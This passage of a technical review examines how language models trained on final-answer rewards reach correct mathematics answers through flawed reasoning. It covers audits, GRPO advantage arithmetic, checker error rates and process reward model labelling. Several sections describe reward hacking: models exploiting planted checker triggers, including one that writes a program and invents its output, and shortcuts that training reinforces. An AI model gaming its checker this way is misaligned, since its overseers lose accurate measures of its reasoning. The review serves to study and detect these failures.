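The last row is the most recent count and covers about 100 mathematics solutions, so its interval is wide, from roughly 37% to 56%. The same experts found a rate of 26.5% in physics. These rates are high for strong models, although the problems were much harder than most of those in MATH.

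The last column can't be read as a ranking or a trend over time, most obviously because the problems were chosen differently. Mang and colleagues picked their 32 questions because a small model had reached the right answer to each at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. These questions are therefore unusually likely to produce flawed positives, and GPT-5's 14% doesn't directly measure its rate on ordinary problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 30% on this set and only about 10% on MathArena. The inequality questions have a different bias, because half of them offer six possible relations and a random choice is right one time in six.

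Studies also differ in what they count as a flaw. Sheng and colleagues fail a solution that relies on a rounded value of √2, which a less strict grader might accept. They also fail solutions that skip steps, which Yeadon and colleagues allow. Mang and colleagues note that o4-mini's solutions were so terse that annotators had trouble assessing them, which may have raised the model's rate.

Finally, the readers make different errors. On solutions that people had also labelled, the arithmetic judge used by Sheng and colleagues was right only 71% of the time, while the other three were right 91% to 96% of the time. Requiring a solution to pass every judge means that more sound solutions are rejected. If four judges each falsely flagged 5% of sound solutions independently, together they would reject 18.5%. Human readers also differ. The rate that Uesato and colleagues found depended heavily on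 whether one rater or both had to find a mistake.

Comparisons within a study are safer because the problems, standard and readers stay the same. Wang, Yang and colleagues had people read solutions by several models and found that the rate for Qwen2.5-Math-72B rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. On AIME problems, general models had higher rates than models specialized in mathematics. Even a specialized model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than the general Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often. Better accuracy does not guarantee better reasoning. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* used a trained scoring model and found that the rate fell at first as models' final-answer accuracy rose, but then levelled off at about 20%.

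### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers often let a model try each problem many times. *Pass@N* is the share of problems for which at least one of N solutions has the right answer. *Verified pass@N* is the share for which at least one solution has both the right answer and sound reasoning. If one attempt at a problem is sound with probability s and a flawed positive with probability f, and the attempts are independent, the chance of success on that problem is

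pass@N: 1 − (1 − s − f)^N

verified pass@N: 1 − (1 − s)^N

Suppose a model cannot solve a problem soundly (s = 0) but reaches the right answer by luck once in 200 attempts. Its chance of passing is 0.5% with one attempt, 27% with 64 and 99% with 1,024, while the verified figure stays at zero.

AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so a program that printed random integers in that range would have an expected pass@1024 of 64%. Mang and colleagues measured about 58% on AIME 2024 for a model with 4 billion parameters trained on final answers. Its verified pass@1024 was only 26.7%, a gap of 31.2 points, and the verified figure had almost stopped rising by 64 attempts. The model solved some problems soundly, so it was not guessing at random, but a pass@1024 of 58% on this test is not by itself evidence of reasoning ability.

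Lewkowycz and colleagues saw the same effect in Minerva, whose pass@256 on MATH was 84.5%. They inspected problems that the model had passed because of a single correct answer, even though its most common answer was wrong. They estimated that 30% of those correct answers had flawed reasoning, and that pass@256 would be above 68% if such answers were not counted.

In best-of-N, a reward model scores all N solutions and selects the highest-scoring one. Wang, Yang and colleagues found a much lower flawed-positive rate for best-of-N than for pass@N on AIME problems. However, a gap between final-answer accuracy and human-checked accuracy remained at every N they tried, and also when they used a reward model to guide a search step by step.

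Verified pass@N can overstate how many problems a model solves soundly when another model does the verifying, because one wrongly accepted solution is enough to count a problem as solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the verifier Mang and colleagues used, accepted 9 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed, or 3%. At that rate, if a model produces 100 flawed positives for a problem and the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is accepted is 95%. An auditor can guard against this by having people read the accepted solutions to each problem until they find a sound one. On AIME 2024, with 30 problems and a verified pass@1024 of 26.7%, that would mean checking about eight problems.

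## What training on final answers does to the reasoning

An audit measures how many of a model's correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, but not whether training caused the flaws. The model may have had them from the start, and training on final answers may have made them rarer or more common. Researchers have reported both results, and both can be true. The formula used to compute training updates from rewards helps explain why.

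### How GRPO treats a flawed solution

GRPO computes each solution's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the other solutions to the same problem. The table applies the formula to two invented groups of eight solutions, one from early in a model's training and one from later. A right answer gets a reward of +1 and a wrong answer −1, as in *FAPO*. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because the formula normalizes the rewards within each group.

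| | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions | 1 | 4 |
| Flawed positives | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 2 |
| Mean reward | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Advantage of each right answer | +1.29 | +0.58 |
| Advantage of each wrong answer | −0.77 | −1.73 |

In the early group, the sound solution and the two flawed positives each get an advantage of (1 + 0.25) ÷ 0.97 = +1.29. GRPO applies that advantage to every token in a solution, so training strengthens an invalid step as much as the valid steps around it. The two flawed positives together receive two thirds of the group's positive advantage.

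The late advantage is smaller because correct answers to this problem have become common, but it is still positive. If the model later answers correctly in all eight attempts, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Training on the problem then has no further effect, so any flawed solutions in the group stay as likely as they were.

### Equal accuracy, unequal reasoning

Uesato and colleagues compared two ways of training the same 70-billion-parameter base model on GSM8K. In the first, the method behind the face-mask example, the model learns to imitate its own solutions that reach the right answer. They started it with a prompt of five worked examples, ran five rounds and kept the best model. In the second, they trained the base model to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. They trained a third model with the second method and then a version of the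 first. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and gave its most common answer.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Flawed share of right answers | Range between strict and lenient counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |

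The first two models have nearly the same final-answer accuracy, but the first has nearly twice the second's rate of reasoning errors. The size of this difference is uncertain because the two raters of each solution often disagreed, so the ranges overlap considerably.

The starting point seems to matter. The third model was first trained to imitate human-written solutions, then trained on final answers. The second step improved accuracy by about two points and left the rate of reasoning errors roughly unchanged. Before any training, the base model got 41.5% of final answers wrong, but the researchers did not measure its reasoning errors. We therefore can't tell whether training on final answers made the reasoning worse or only improved it less than imitation did.

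### The flawed share during training

*FAPO* tracked flawed reasoning over time. It used Qwen3-32B as a judge to look for unreliable reasoning in three models' solutions to DAPO-Math, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. Before any further training, the judge flagged 20% to 40% of the solutions with correct answers.

The researchers then sorted problems by how often a model solved them, as a stand-in for stages of learning. Flawed positives were common on problems the model rarely got right and much less common on those it usually got right, which suggests the flaws should fade as a model improves. But when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its accuracy rose steadily while the share of its correct answers that had flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

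If flawed positives remain a constant share of correct answers, their number grows with accuracy. For example, if that share is 30% and accuracy doubles from 30% to 60%, flawed positives rise from 9% of all attempts to 18%. Attempts without sound reasoning fall from 79% to 58%, so the chance that such an attempt still reaches the right answer rises from 11% to 31%. The model has become better at reasoning soundly, but also at reaching right answers without sound reasoning.

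Errors by the judge may explain part of the flat line. If Qwen3-32B wrongly flags a fixed share of sound solutions, the share it flags overall cannot fall below that level, however well the trained model reasons.

The researchers describe flawed positives as stepping stones. A model that can't yet write a sound solution to a problem gets some reward through shortcuts, which speeds up its early progress. When the researchers penalised flawed positives from the start, early gains came more slowly. Later, when the model can write sound solutions, the same shortcuts take up probability that could go to those solutions.

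### The argument that sound reasoning wins anyway

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that a final-answer reward improves reasoning even though it never checks a step. They assume that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Let α be the first probability, β the second, and p the share of the model's solutions to a problem that reason soundly. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is

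μ = pα + (1 − p)β

In a large group with standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (α − μ) ÷ σ = (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

unsound reasoning: (β − μ) ÷ σ = −p(α − β) ÷ σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes sound reasoning more likely.

The early group above fits this result. Its sound solution has an advantage of +1.29, and its seven other solutions average −0.18, with five wrong answers at −0.77 and two flawed positives at +1.29. The theorem therefore implies that unsound reasoning as a whole becomes rarer, but not that flawed positives become a smaller share of the right answers, the share that *FAPO* tracked.

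The same algebra applies to a single flawed method. If the method reaches the right answer with probability m, its average advantage is (m − μ) ÷ σ, so training strengthens it whenever it does better than the model's current average on that problem. A shortcut that works half the time has an average advantage of +0.26 when the model gets 3 attempts in 8 right. When the model gets 6 in 8 right, the advantage is −0.58 and training starts to remove the shortcut, as it should once the model has better methods. A shortcut that always works on the training problems never falls below the average, so the reward never discourages it.

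Wen and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, since a base model may have incorrect habits that happen to produce right answers, and training could then reinforce them.

### Testing the argument with a small judge

Wen and colleagues' experiments respond to a popular hypothesis that training on final answers merely makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. The main evidence for this hypothesis is that a base model, given enough attempts, catches up with its trained version on pass@N. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's late successes were lucky. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on final answers, using CoT-Pass@K, their name for verified pass@N with a language model as the verifier.

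The base model caught up with the trained model on plain pass@N and sometimes overtook it. On the verified measure, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on a set with many physics questions.

In this study, the most favourable to final-answer rewards, the researchers also repeated the training themselves and tracked the share of right answers with sound reasoning. This share rose from the first steps, whereas in *FAPO* it stayed flat. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still had flawed reasoning. On harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of right answers with sound reasoning.

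All these verdicts come from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a judge model with only 8 billion parameters. The researchers ran it several times on each solution and checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems.

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested the judge on 720 solutions with right answers and on a copy of each in which a program had changed one number in the middle of the reasoning. The judge accepted 90% of the originals and 92% of the altered copies. Two larger judges each accepted the same percentage of copies as originals, 93% for one and 98% for the other. The small judge also accepted most solutions with a wrong final answer.

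Changing one number is a mild test, since the rest of the solution still uses the correct value, and an annotator who records harmless slips separately would not call such a solution flawed. But the researchers also deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and put the answer back after the gap, and this barely changed the judges' acceptance rates either.

A judge that accepts too much flawed reasoning doesn't fully explain the result of Wen and colleagues. Wrong acceptances help whichever model reaches more correct answers through flawed reasoning. If that is the base model, as they argue, a lenient judge would make the gap between the two models look smaller than it is. A judge that rejected sound but untidy solutions from the base model would be a bigger threat to their conclusion, because it would create a gap where none existed.

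The measure may also be becoming less useful. Taşaltı and colleagues found that requiring a judge's approval lowered pass@N by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 points for a current generation of models. Newer models may reason better, or the judge may base its verdict mostly on the final answer, which newer models usually get right. We can't determine which explanation is correct from the verdicts of a judge that misses planted errors.

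### When the reasoning improves and when it does not

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems that small models solved less than 10% of the time before training. Of the problems that earned a reward at least once, the models learned about half. They kept getting occasional right answers on the other half, but their success rate stayed low.

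GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning behind right answers from 0 to 5. On the problems that the trained model learned, the reasoning improved substantially early in training. On the others, it often remained poor. One of those problems asks for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The conditions simplify to x + y ≤ 4 and z ≤ 4, which describe a prism with a base area of 8, a height of 4 and a volume of 32. The trained model instead described a flat square with corners such as (0, 0, −8), although the problem rules out negative coordinates. It calculated the square's area as 256 instead of 128, then multiplied by 1/8 for no good reason and got the correct answer of 32.

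Rewarding this solution does little to improve the model's success, because nothing in it carries over to other problems. When Chen and colleagues forced every group to contain one right answer and seven wrong ones, the difference between the two kinds of problem remained. The formula from Wen and colleagues suggests a reason. If a model never reasons soundly about a problem, p is 0, and the average advantage of its unsound solutions is also 0. Training makes each lucky guess more likely and the unlucky ones less likely, but the model's next guess is usually different.

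Reasoning can also stay poor because the model can get the answer without it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzle. They asked a second model to work out the answer from the written reasoning, once with the question and once without it. If the two answers agree, the reasoning probably contains enough to determine the answer. After training, agreement fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

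On the tasks with the least useful reasoning, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first, or better. Rewarding the answer puts no pressure on the written steps if the answer doesn't depend on them. Tasks with clearer reasoning before training also tended to have clearer reasoning after it (a rank correlation of 0.62), and a small amount of training on good worked solutions beforehand raised the scores.

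The same training can reduce a larger model's reasoning errors but make a smaller model mostly stop reasoning. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), a judge read 80 solutions to complex problems by each model before and after training. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the share of solutions with derivation errors fell from 85% to 47.5%. For the model with 3 billion, the share with no reasoning rose from 27.5% to 96%.

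*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that accuracy on multimodal tasks, which typically combine text with images, rose only from 51% to 54%. Meanwhile, the share of solutions whose reasoning was inconsistent with their answer rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that after training on final answers, a model's reasoning steps on GSM8K were more consistent with one another, particularly on problems it had newly learned to solve. The researchers warn that consistent steps do not necessarily form a valid solution.

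A base model may also look worse than it is because of its prompt. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a prompt that suppresses its usual thinking. They estimated a direction in the model's weights from its own unlabelled outputs and moved the weights along it once, without optimising any reward. Accuracy on held-out MATH problems rose by 13.8 points, and responses became about four times longer. They chose the size of the move by looking at a model trained on final answers, though.

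They then split the weight changes from 40 steps of ordinary training into two parts. The first, made up of six directions of this kind, reproduced about 60% of the gain in accuracy, which suggests that much of the early progress came from habits the model already had. The remaining changes made the model better at recovering when the researchers started it on a solution that contained an error. So training added something, but comparing the trained model with a base model that isn't prompted to think would exaggerate how much. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) goes further, concluding that such training changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors.

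### One number for a checker's errors

Researchers who study faulty rewards often summarise a checker's two error rates as

J = 1 − wrong-acceptance rate − wrong-rejection rate

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that passes good and bad solutions equally often. It is negative if the checker passes bad solutions more often than good ones.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, of which 400 are sound, 150 are flawed positives and 450 have wrong answers. An answer matcher passes the 550 with correct answers. If the designer intends to reward only sound reasoning, 600 solutions should get no reward, but the matcher passes 150 of them, so the wrong-acceptance rate is 25%. The matcher rejects no sound solutions, so J = 1 − 150/600 = 0.75. J is the same quantity as α − β in the argument by Wen and colleagues, so their assumption is that J is positive.

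Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rate or Fate?* that under GRPO, the average advantage of good solutions exceeds that of bad ones by J ÷ σ. In their model, the share of bad solutions shrinks to nothing if J is above 0, drifts randomly if J is 0, and grows until they take over if J is below 0. As long as J is positive, its size affects the speed of learning but not the final result. They tested this by randomly reversing rewards while training a model to write Python programs. The model improved when J was above 0 and got worse when J was below 0.

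A J of 0.75 looks comfortable by this account, but it can fall as the model changes. Suppose that after more training the 1,000 solutions consist of 700 sound ones, 260 flawed positives and 40 wrong answers. Flawed positives are still 27% of the right answers, but now 260 of the 300 undeserving solutions pass, and J has fallen to 0.13. The answer matcher hasn't changed, but training has removed most of the solutions it could distinguish from sound ones.

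J also treats all bad solutions as one kind. Rad and colleagues also found that when the checker rewards several methods equally, the one that starts out most common eventually replaces the others. An answer matcher gives a shortcut that always produces the right answer the same reward as a sound method. If the model begins by using the shortcut more often than the sound method, the shortcut should therefore replace it.

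### Random errors and errors that a model can produce at will

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the solution deserves reward. Suppose a checker reverses 40% of its verdicts at random. It passes 60% of good solutions and 40% of bad ones, so J, the difference between those rates, is 0.2. The policy can't write anything that makes an error more likely, and good solutions still earn more reward on average over many groups.

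Gupta and Joshi describe a similar experiment, in which training reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was 0.4. Slower learning also lowers the final score if training stops after a fixed time. In the Python experiments, models trained at a J of 0.3 scored 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 under correct rewards.

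*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random checker errors with errors that a model can learn to cause. The researchers trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which let them measure true accuracy throughout. They deliberately introduced errors into the checker in different ways.

Moderate random errors by the checker delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. A checker that rejected correct answers in a common layout had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that layout. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. In one run, the checker passed any solution that contained the word "Certainly", and in another, any that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

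The two words had different effects because they came with different habits. A solution can open with "Certainly!" and then do the sum properly, so accuracy rose for a while. Once nearly every solution had the word, whole groups passed, all advantages were zero, and the model had little left to learn from. With "python", the model wrote a short program and made up its output. In one example, it gave −33.0534 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637. Training rewarded this habit, which replaced the arithmetic that had worked.

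To generalise from these cases, Egashira and colleagues tried many three-token phrases as triggers. They defined a phrase's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage that solutions containing it would have under a correct checker. Common phrases led to collapse if this value was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear before they did any harm. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

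The checker's error rate before training poorly predicted the results of training. One version accepted any answer within a certain distance above or below the true one, and accuracy levelled off. Another accepted only answers on one side, which halved the range. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the results were worse, especially for one of the two models. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range steadily pushed the models towards answers that were too high or too low.

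They planted these errors themselves, and the errors in real checkers may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes this distinction and studies wrong acceptances by a test suite already in use. Gupta and Joshi report that leaky tests for short Python programs inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on held-out problems, and that the wrong acceptances did not increase over 800 training steps.

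The planted triggers let wrong answers pass, whereas a flawed positive has to reach the right answer. Applying these results to flawed reasoning therefore means asking how reliably a model can get there with each kind of flaw. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 fails on most other fractions, so the errors it causes should behave much like random ones. Inferring a general rule from three or four cases works on many competition problems, and a model can try it on almost any of them. A model can also write unrelated steps in front of an answer it has memorised. These two habits are closer to "Certainly" and "python" than to random errors, and a J measured before training can't be used to predict which of them the model will come to rely on. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and at the end of training.

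## Scoring each step with a trained process reward model

An answer matcher gives a flawed positive the same reward as a sound solution, so distinguishing them requires checking the steps. A *process reward model* is trained to score each step of a solution, usually from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be valid. Developers use the scores to choose among several solutions, to guide a search or to reward a model in training. The quality of the scores depends heavily on the step labels used to train the process reward model. The cheapest way to produce those labels also relies on comparing final answers, so it can again reward incorrect steps that lead to correct answers.

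### From a solution to a score

Software first splits the solution into steps, usually at blank lines, but models don't place blank lines consistently. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions broke into fragments too short to judge, while others packed several parts of an argument into one paragraph. For ProcessBench, they removed all line breaks and had a language model insert new ones between complete steps. *StepWiser* (2025) also divides reasoning into coherent chunks before scoring it. Chunk size matters because each chunk gets only one label, even if it contains a valid calculation and an invalid conclusion.

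Each step then needs a label, 1 for valid or 0 for invalid, which the model learns to predict. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, started from a language model for mathematics. They replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and read that number at the end of each step. Training minimised the cross-entropy loss

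loss = −[y × ln s + (1 − y) × ln(1 − s)]

where y is the label and s is the score. If the model gives a step 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the label is 1 and 2.30 when it is 0. A label of 1 on an invalid step therefore teaches the model to approve of similar steps.

To compare whole solutions, developers combine the step scores into one number. If four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.95, the product is 0.32, the minimum is 0.40 and the last score is 0.95. Using only the last score would therefore miss the doubtful third step. The product equals the probability that every step is valid, provided that each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier ones are. The product also penalises length: twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, while five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, even though each step of the longer solution scores higher. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju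 and colleagues, 2024) found little difference between the product and the minimum in practice. When the paper's model was used to choose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, the chosen answer was right 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

A threshold determines which step scores count as errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) locates the error at the first step that scores below 0.5. That threshold makes sense only if the scores are accurate probabilities, and often they aren't. The model that Lightman and colleagues trained was biased towards rating steps as correct. When they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as incorrect if its estimated probability of being bad exceeded 20%. For two models, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result on GSM8K, which may not suit harder problems.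 For an audit, it is safer to choose the threshold using hand-labelled solutions that reach correct answers on the kind of problem being audited.

### Labels from people

The first labels came from people. Uesato and colleagues used annotators' judgements of the first major mistake, and Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected similar labels on a much larger scale. Their PRM800K dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative and, in the main phase, stopped at the first negative step. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method.

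To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but scored highly with their current model. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. But it must also make flawed positives, the cases of interest here, rare in PRM800K, so a model trained on it learns what an invalid step looks like mainly from solutions whose final answers are also wrong.

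With 1,860 solutions to choose from, the process reward model picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 69.6% for a majority vote and 72.4% for an *outcome reward model*, which learns to predict whether the final answer is right. These figures count final answers, so they don't measure how often the chosen solution's reasoning was sound. A second experiment bears more directly on flawed positives. The researchers trained two small outcome reward models on the same solutions but labeled a solution correct for the first model if its answer matched the key, and for the second only if the large process reward model approved every step. The second model chose right answers noticeably more often, which the researchers attribute to better labels for flawed positives.

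### Labels from sampled continuations

Labelling by hand is expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the people with a language model called a completer. To label a step, the completer takes the problem and the solution up to and including that step, and writes the rest several times. A program compares each final answer with the answer key. The *soft label* is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

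Suppose a step is invalid but 6 of 8 continuations from it still reach the right answer. Its soft label is 0.75 and its hard label is 1, so the process reward model learns to score it highly. The completer may have ignored or silently corrected the mistake, as a capable model often can on an easy problem. It may also have built on the mistake and reached the right answer by luck, which makes the continuation a flawed positive too. The label measures how easy it is to reach the answer from that point, not whether the step is valid.

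The face-mask solution from GSM8K is an even worse case. Its second line contains the false statement "2 days in a day" but also the product, 12. A completer given this line only has to repeat the 12, so all eight continuations would probably succeed and the line would get a perfect label.

This is a general problem with flawed positives. The original solution already continued from the invalid step to the right answer, so researchers are labelling a step from which they know recovery is possible. Continuation labels give each step credit for the answers that come after it, much as a final-answer reward gives a whole solution credit for its answer, and in both cases the checker compares only answers.

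Sampling more continuations makes the hard label worse. If each continuation has a 20% chance of recovering from an invalid step, the chance that at least one does so is 59% with four continuations and 83% with eight. *Math-Shepherd* compared its hard labels with manual labels for 160 GSM8K steps and found that they were 86% accurate with four continuations but less accurate with more.

Requiring more continuations to succeed would catch more invalid steps, but it would also reject valid steps on hard problems. If a completer solves a problem 10% of the time from a valid step, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the step gets a 0 even under the most lenient rule. Zhang and colleagues tried stricter rules, up to one that accepts a step only if all eight continuations succeed. Stricter rules gave worse results, so they recommend accepting a step if any continuation succeeds. No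 threshold reliably separates valid steps from invalid ones, because a recoverable error and a valid step on a hard problem can have the same success rate.

Generating continuations also takes a lot of compute. A solution with 12 steps and eight continuations per step needs 96 of them. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a method that uses binary search to find the first wrong step, which would mean testing about four steps instead of 12. The search relies on continuations failing from the first invalid step onwards, so it can pick the wrong step if a continuation recovers from an error.

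Some later methods build the fault into their definitions. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) say that reasoning enters a "wrong state" when it can no longer yield the correct answer. They train their model to treat every solution with a right answer as free of wrong states. Under this definition, no solution counts as a flawed positive, even if it reaches the right answer through incorrect reasoning. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for process reward models.

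### Comparing the sources of labels

A third option is to have a stronger language model check each step. *SCAN* (2025) describes this as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller one, so the smaller model is likely to miss the same errors the larger one misses.

Zhang and colleagues compared all three sources. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label and tested it on ProcessBench, where the task is to name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The benchmark's score is also called F1, but it combines two accuracies instead of precision and recall:

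score = 2 × found × passed ÷ (found + passed)

"Found" is the share of incorrect solutions in which the model locates the error at exactly the right step, and "passed" is the share of correct solutions in which it reports no error. A model that reports no error in any solution scores 0.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
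| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (same new data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best ProcessBench score with the least data. In the last column, where the model chooses one of eight solutions and only the final answer counts, continuation labels on the new data came first and human labels third. That test doesn't penalise a scorer for choosing a flawed positive and can penalise it for rejecting one. None of the four beat a majority vote, which got 66.2%.

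On GSM8K, the model trained on the new continuation labels scored 74.0, and the one trained on human labels scored 68.2. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the continuation-trained model scored 19.8 and the one trained on human labels scored 44.3. The continuation-trained model found only 12% of the errors in Omni-MATH and passed only 54% of the correct solutions. Training on human labels generalized much better, even though those labels covered only MATH problems.

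The most relevant test uses the 521 solutions in ProcessBench that have right answers and flawed reasoning. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found the error in about 4% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K in about 33%. (These figures weight every solution equally. The published averages give the seven GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH.)

Both models also miss errors in solutions with wrong answers, so a low figure alone doesn't prove that the labels caused the problem. Comparing detection rates within MATH gives better evidence. The *Math-Shepherd*-trained model found 18.9% of all errors but only 9.6% of those in solutions with right answers, while the PRM800K-trained model found 48.0% and 50.0%. Three other published models trained on continuation labels also did worse on errors in right-answer solutions in MATH. On harder problems they showed no consistent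 difference, but they missed at least about 85% of both kinds of error.

To improve the labels, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the continuations and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed on where the first error was. In an experiment with the 860,000 samples, this removed about 60% of the data, but a model trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on the full set with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's labels. They then applied the filter to 3 million samples and used the result to train two models, released as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The 7-billion-parameter version found the error in about 56% of the flawed positives, and the 72-billion-parameter version in about 66%.

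The filter probably removes many flawed positives. If continuations reach the correct answer despite an error that the stronger model spots, the two methods disagree and the filter drops the solution. This keeps the wrong label out of the training data, but it also removes an example of the kind of solution the model most needs to recognise. Even the larger model misses a third of flawed positives.

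The source of the labels also affects how to combine step scores. With continuation labels, each score predicts whether the solution will eventually reach the right answer, so multiplying the scores counts nearly the same prediction several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for choosing right answers with models trained on these labels, while the product and minimum worked better with human or model-written labels. But the last score mostly reflects whether the final answer looks right, so using it largely gives up on checking the steps. In four published models, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which means those models were behaving like outcome reward models.

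### When final-answer labels teach a model to check steps

An earlier result from Uesato and colleagues seems to contradict all this. They trained an outcome reward model by labeling every step of a solution according to whether the final answer was right. The model's step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

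The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer to check it. Another reason to expect a lower second figure is that a model reading only the early steps can't know whether a later step will go wrong. If a solution starts well and goes wrong in its fifth step, its first four steps are still labelled "incorrect" based on the final answer.

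For the model trained on human-written solutions, choosing solutions with the outcome reward model reduced the flawed-positive rate from 11.4% to 4.4%. Choosing them instead with a process reward model trained on human labels reduced it to 3.5%. The rate includes only solutions with right answers, so the outcome reward model must have learned something about the steps.

Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. It may depend on how hard it is for a model to find the answer without the written steps, and on how rarely wrong steps lead to right answers in such problems. The human labels also came from problems that the model usually got wrong, so the 85% is based on few flawed positives.

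Later results support the warning. The experts who labeled ProcessBench found errors in only 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, which Uesato and colleagues used, but in 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. Zhang and colleagues applied a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model to partial solutions, and it scored 38.9 on ProcessBench. It beat several process reward models trained on continuation labels, but scored only half as high as the team's own model of the same size. Learning to check steps from final answers therefore seems to work best where few right answers come from flawed reasoning.

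### What the benchmarks measure

ProcessBench uses solutions that models wrote without being prompted to make mistakes. Only 521 of its incorrect solutions (23%) have right final answers, so a high score mostly reflects finding errors that an answer matcher would also have caught. An auditor should look at the results for those 521 separately.

For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) instead took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to contain particular errors. This gave 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. The nine categories of test cases include contradictions between steps, false statements made with confidence, theorems that do not apply, and missing conditions. One category consists of alternative correct solutions, which a scorer should accept.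 The overall score is a weighted combination of F1 for valid steps and F1 for invalid ones, and random guessing scores 50.

| Scorer | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 83.8 |
| o1-mini, prompted to find errors | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking, prompted to find errors | – | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to find errors | 61.9 | 66.8 |
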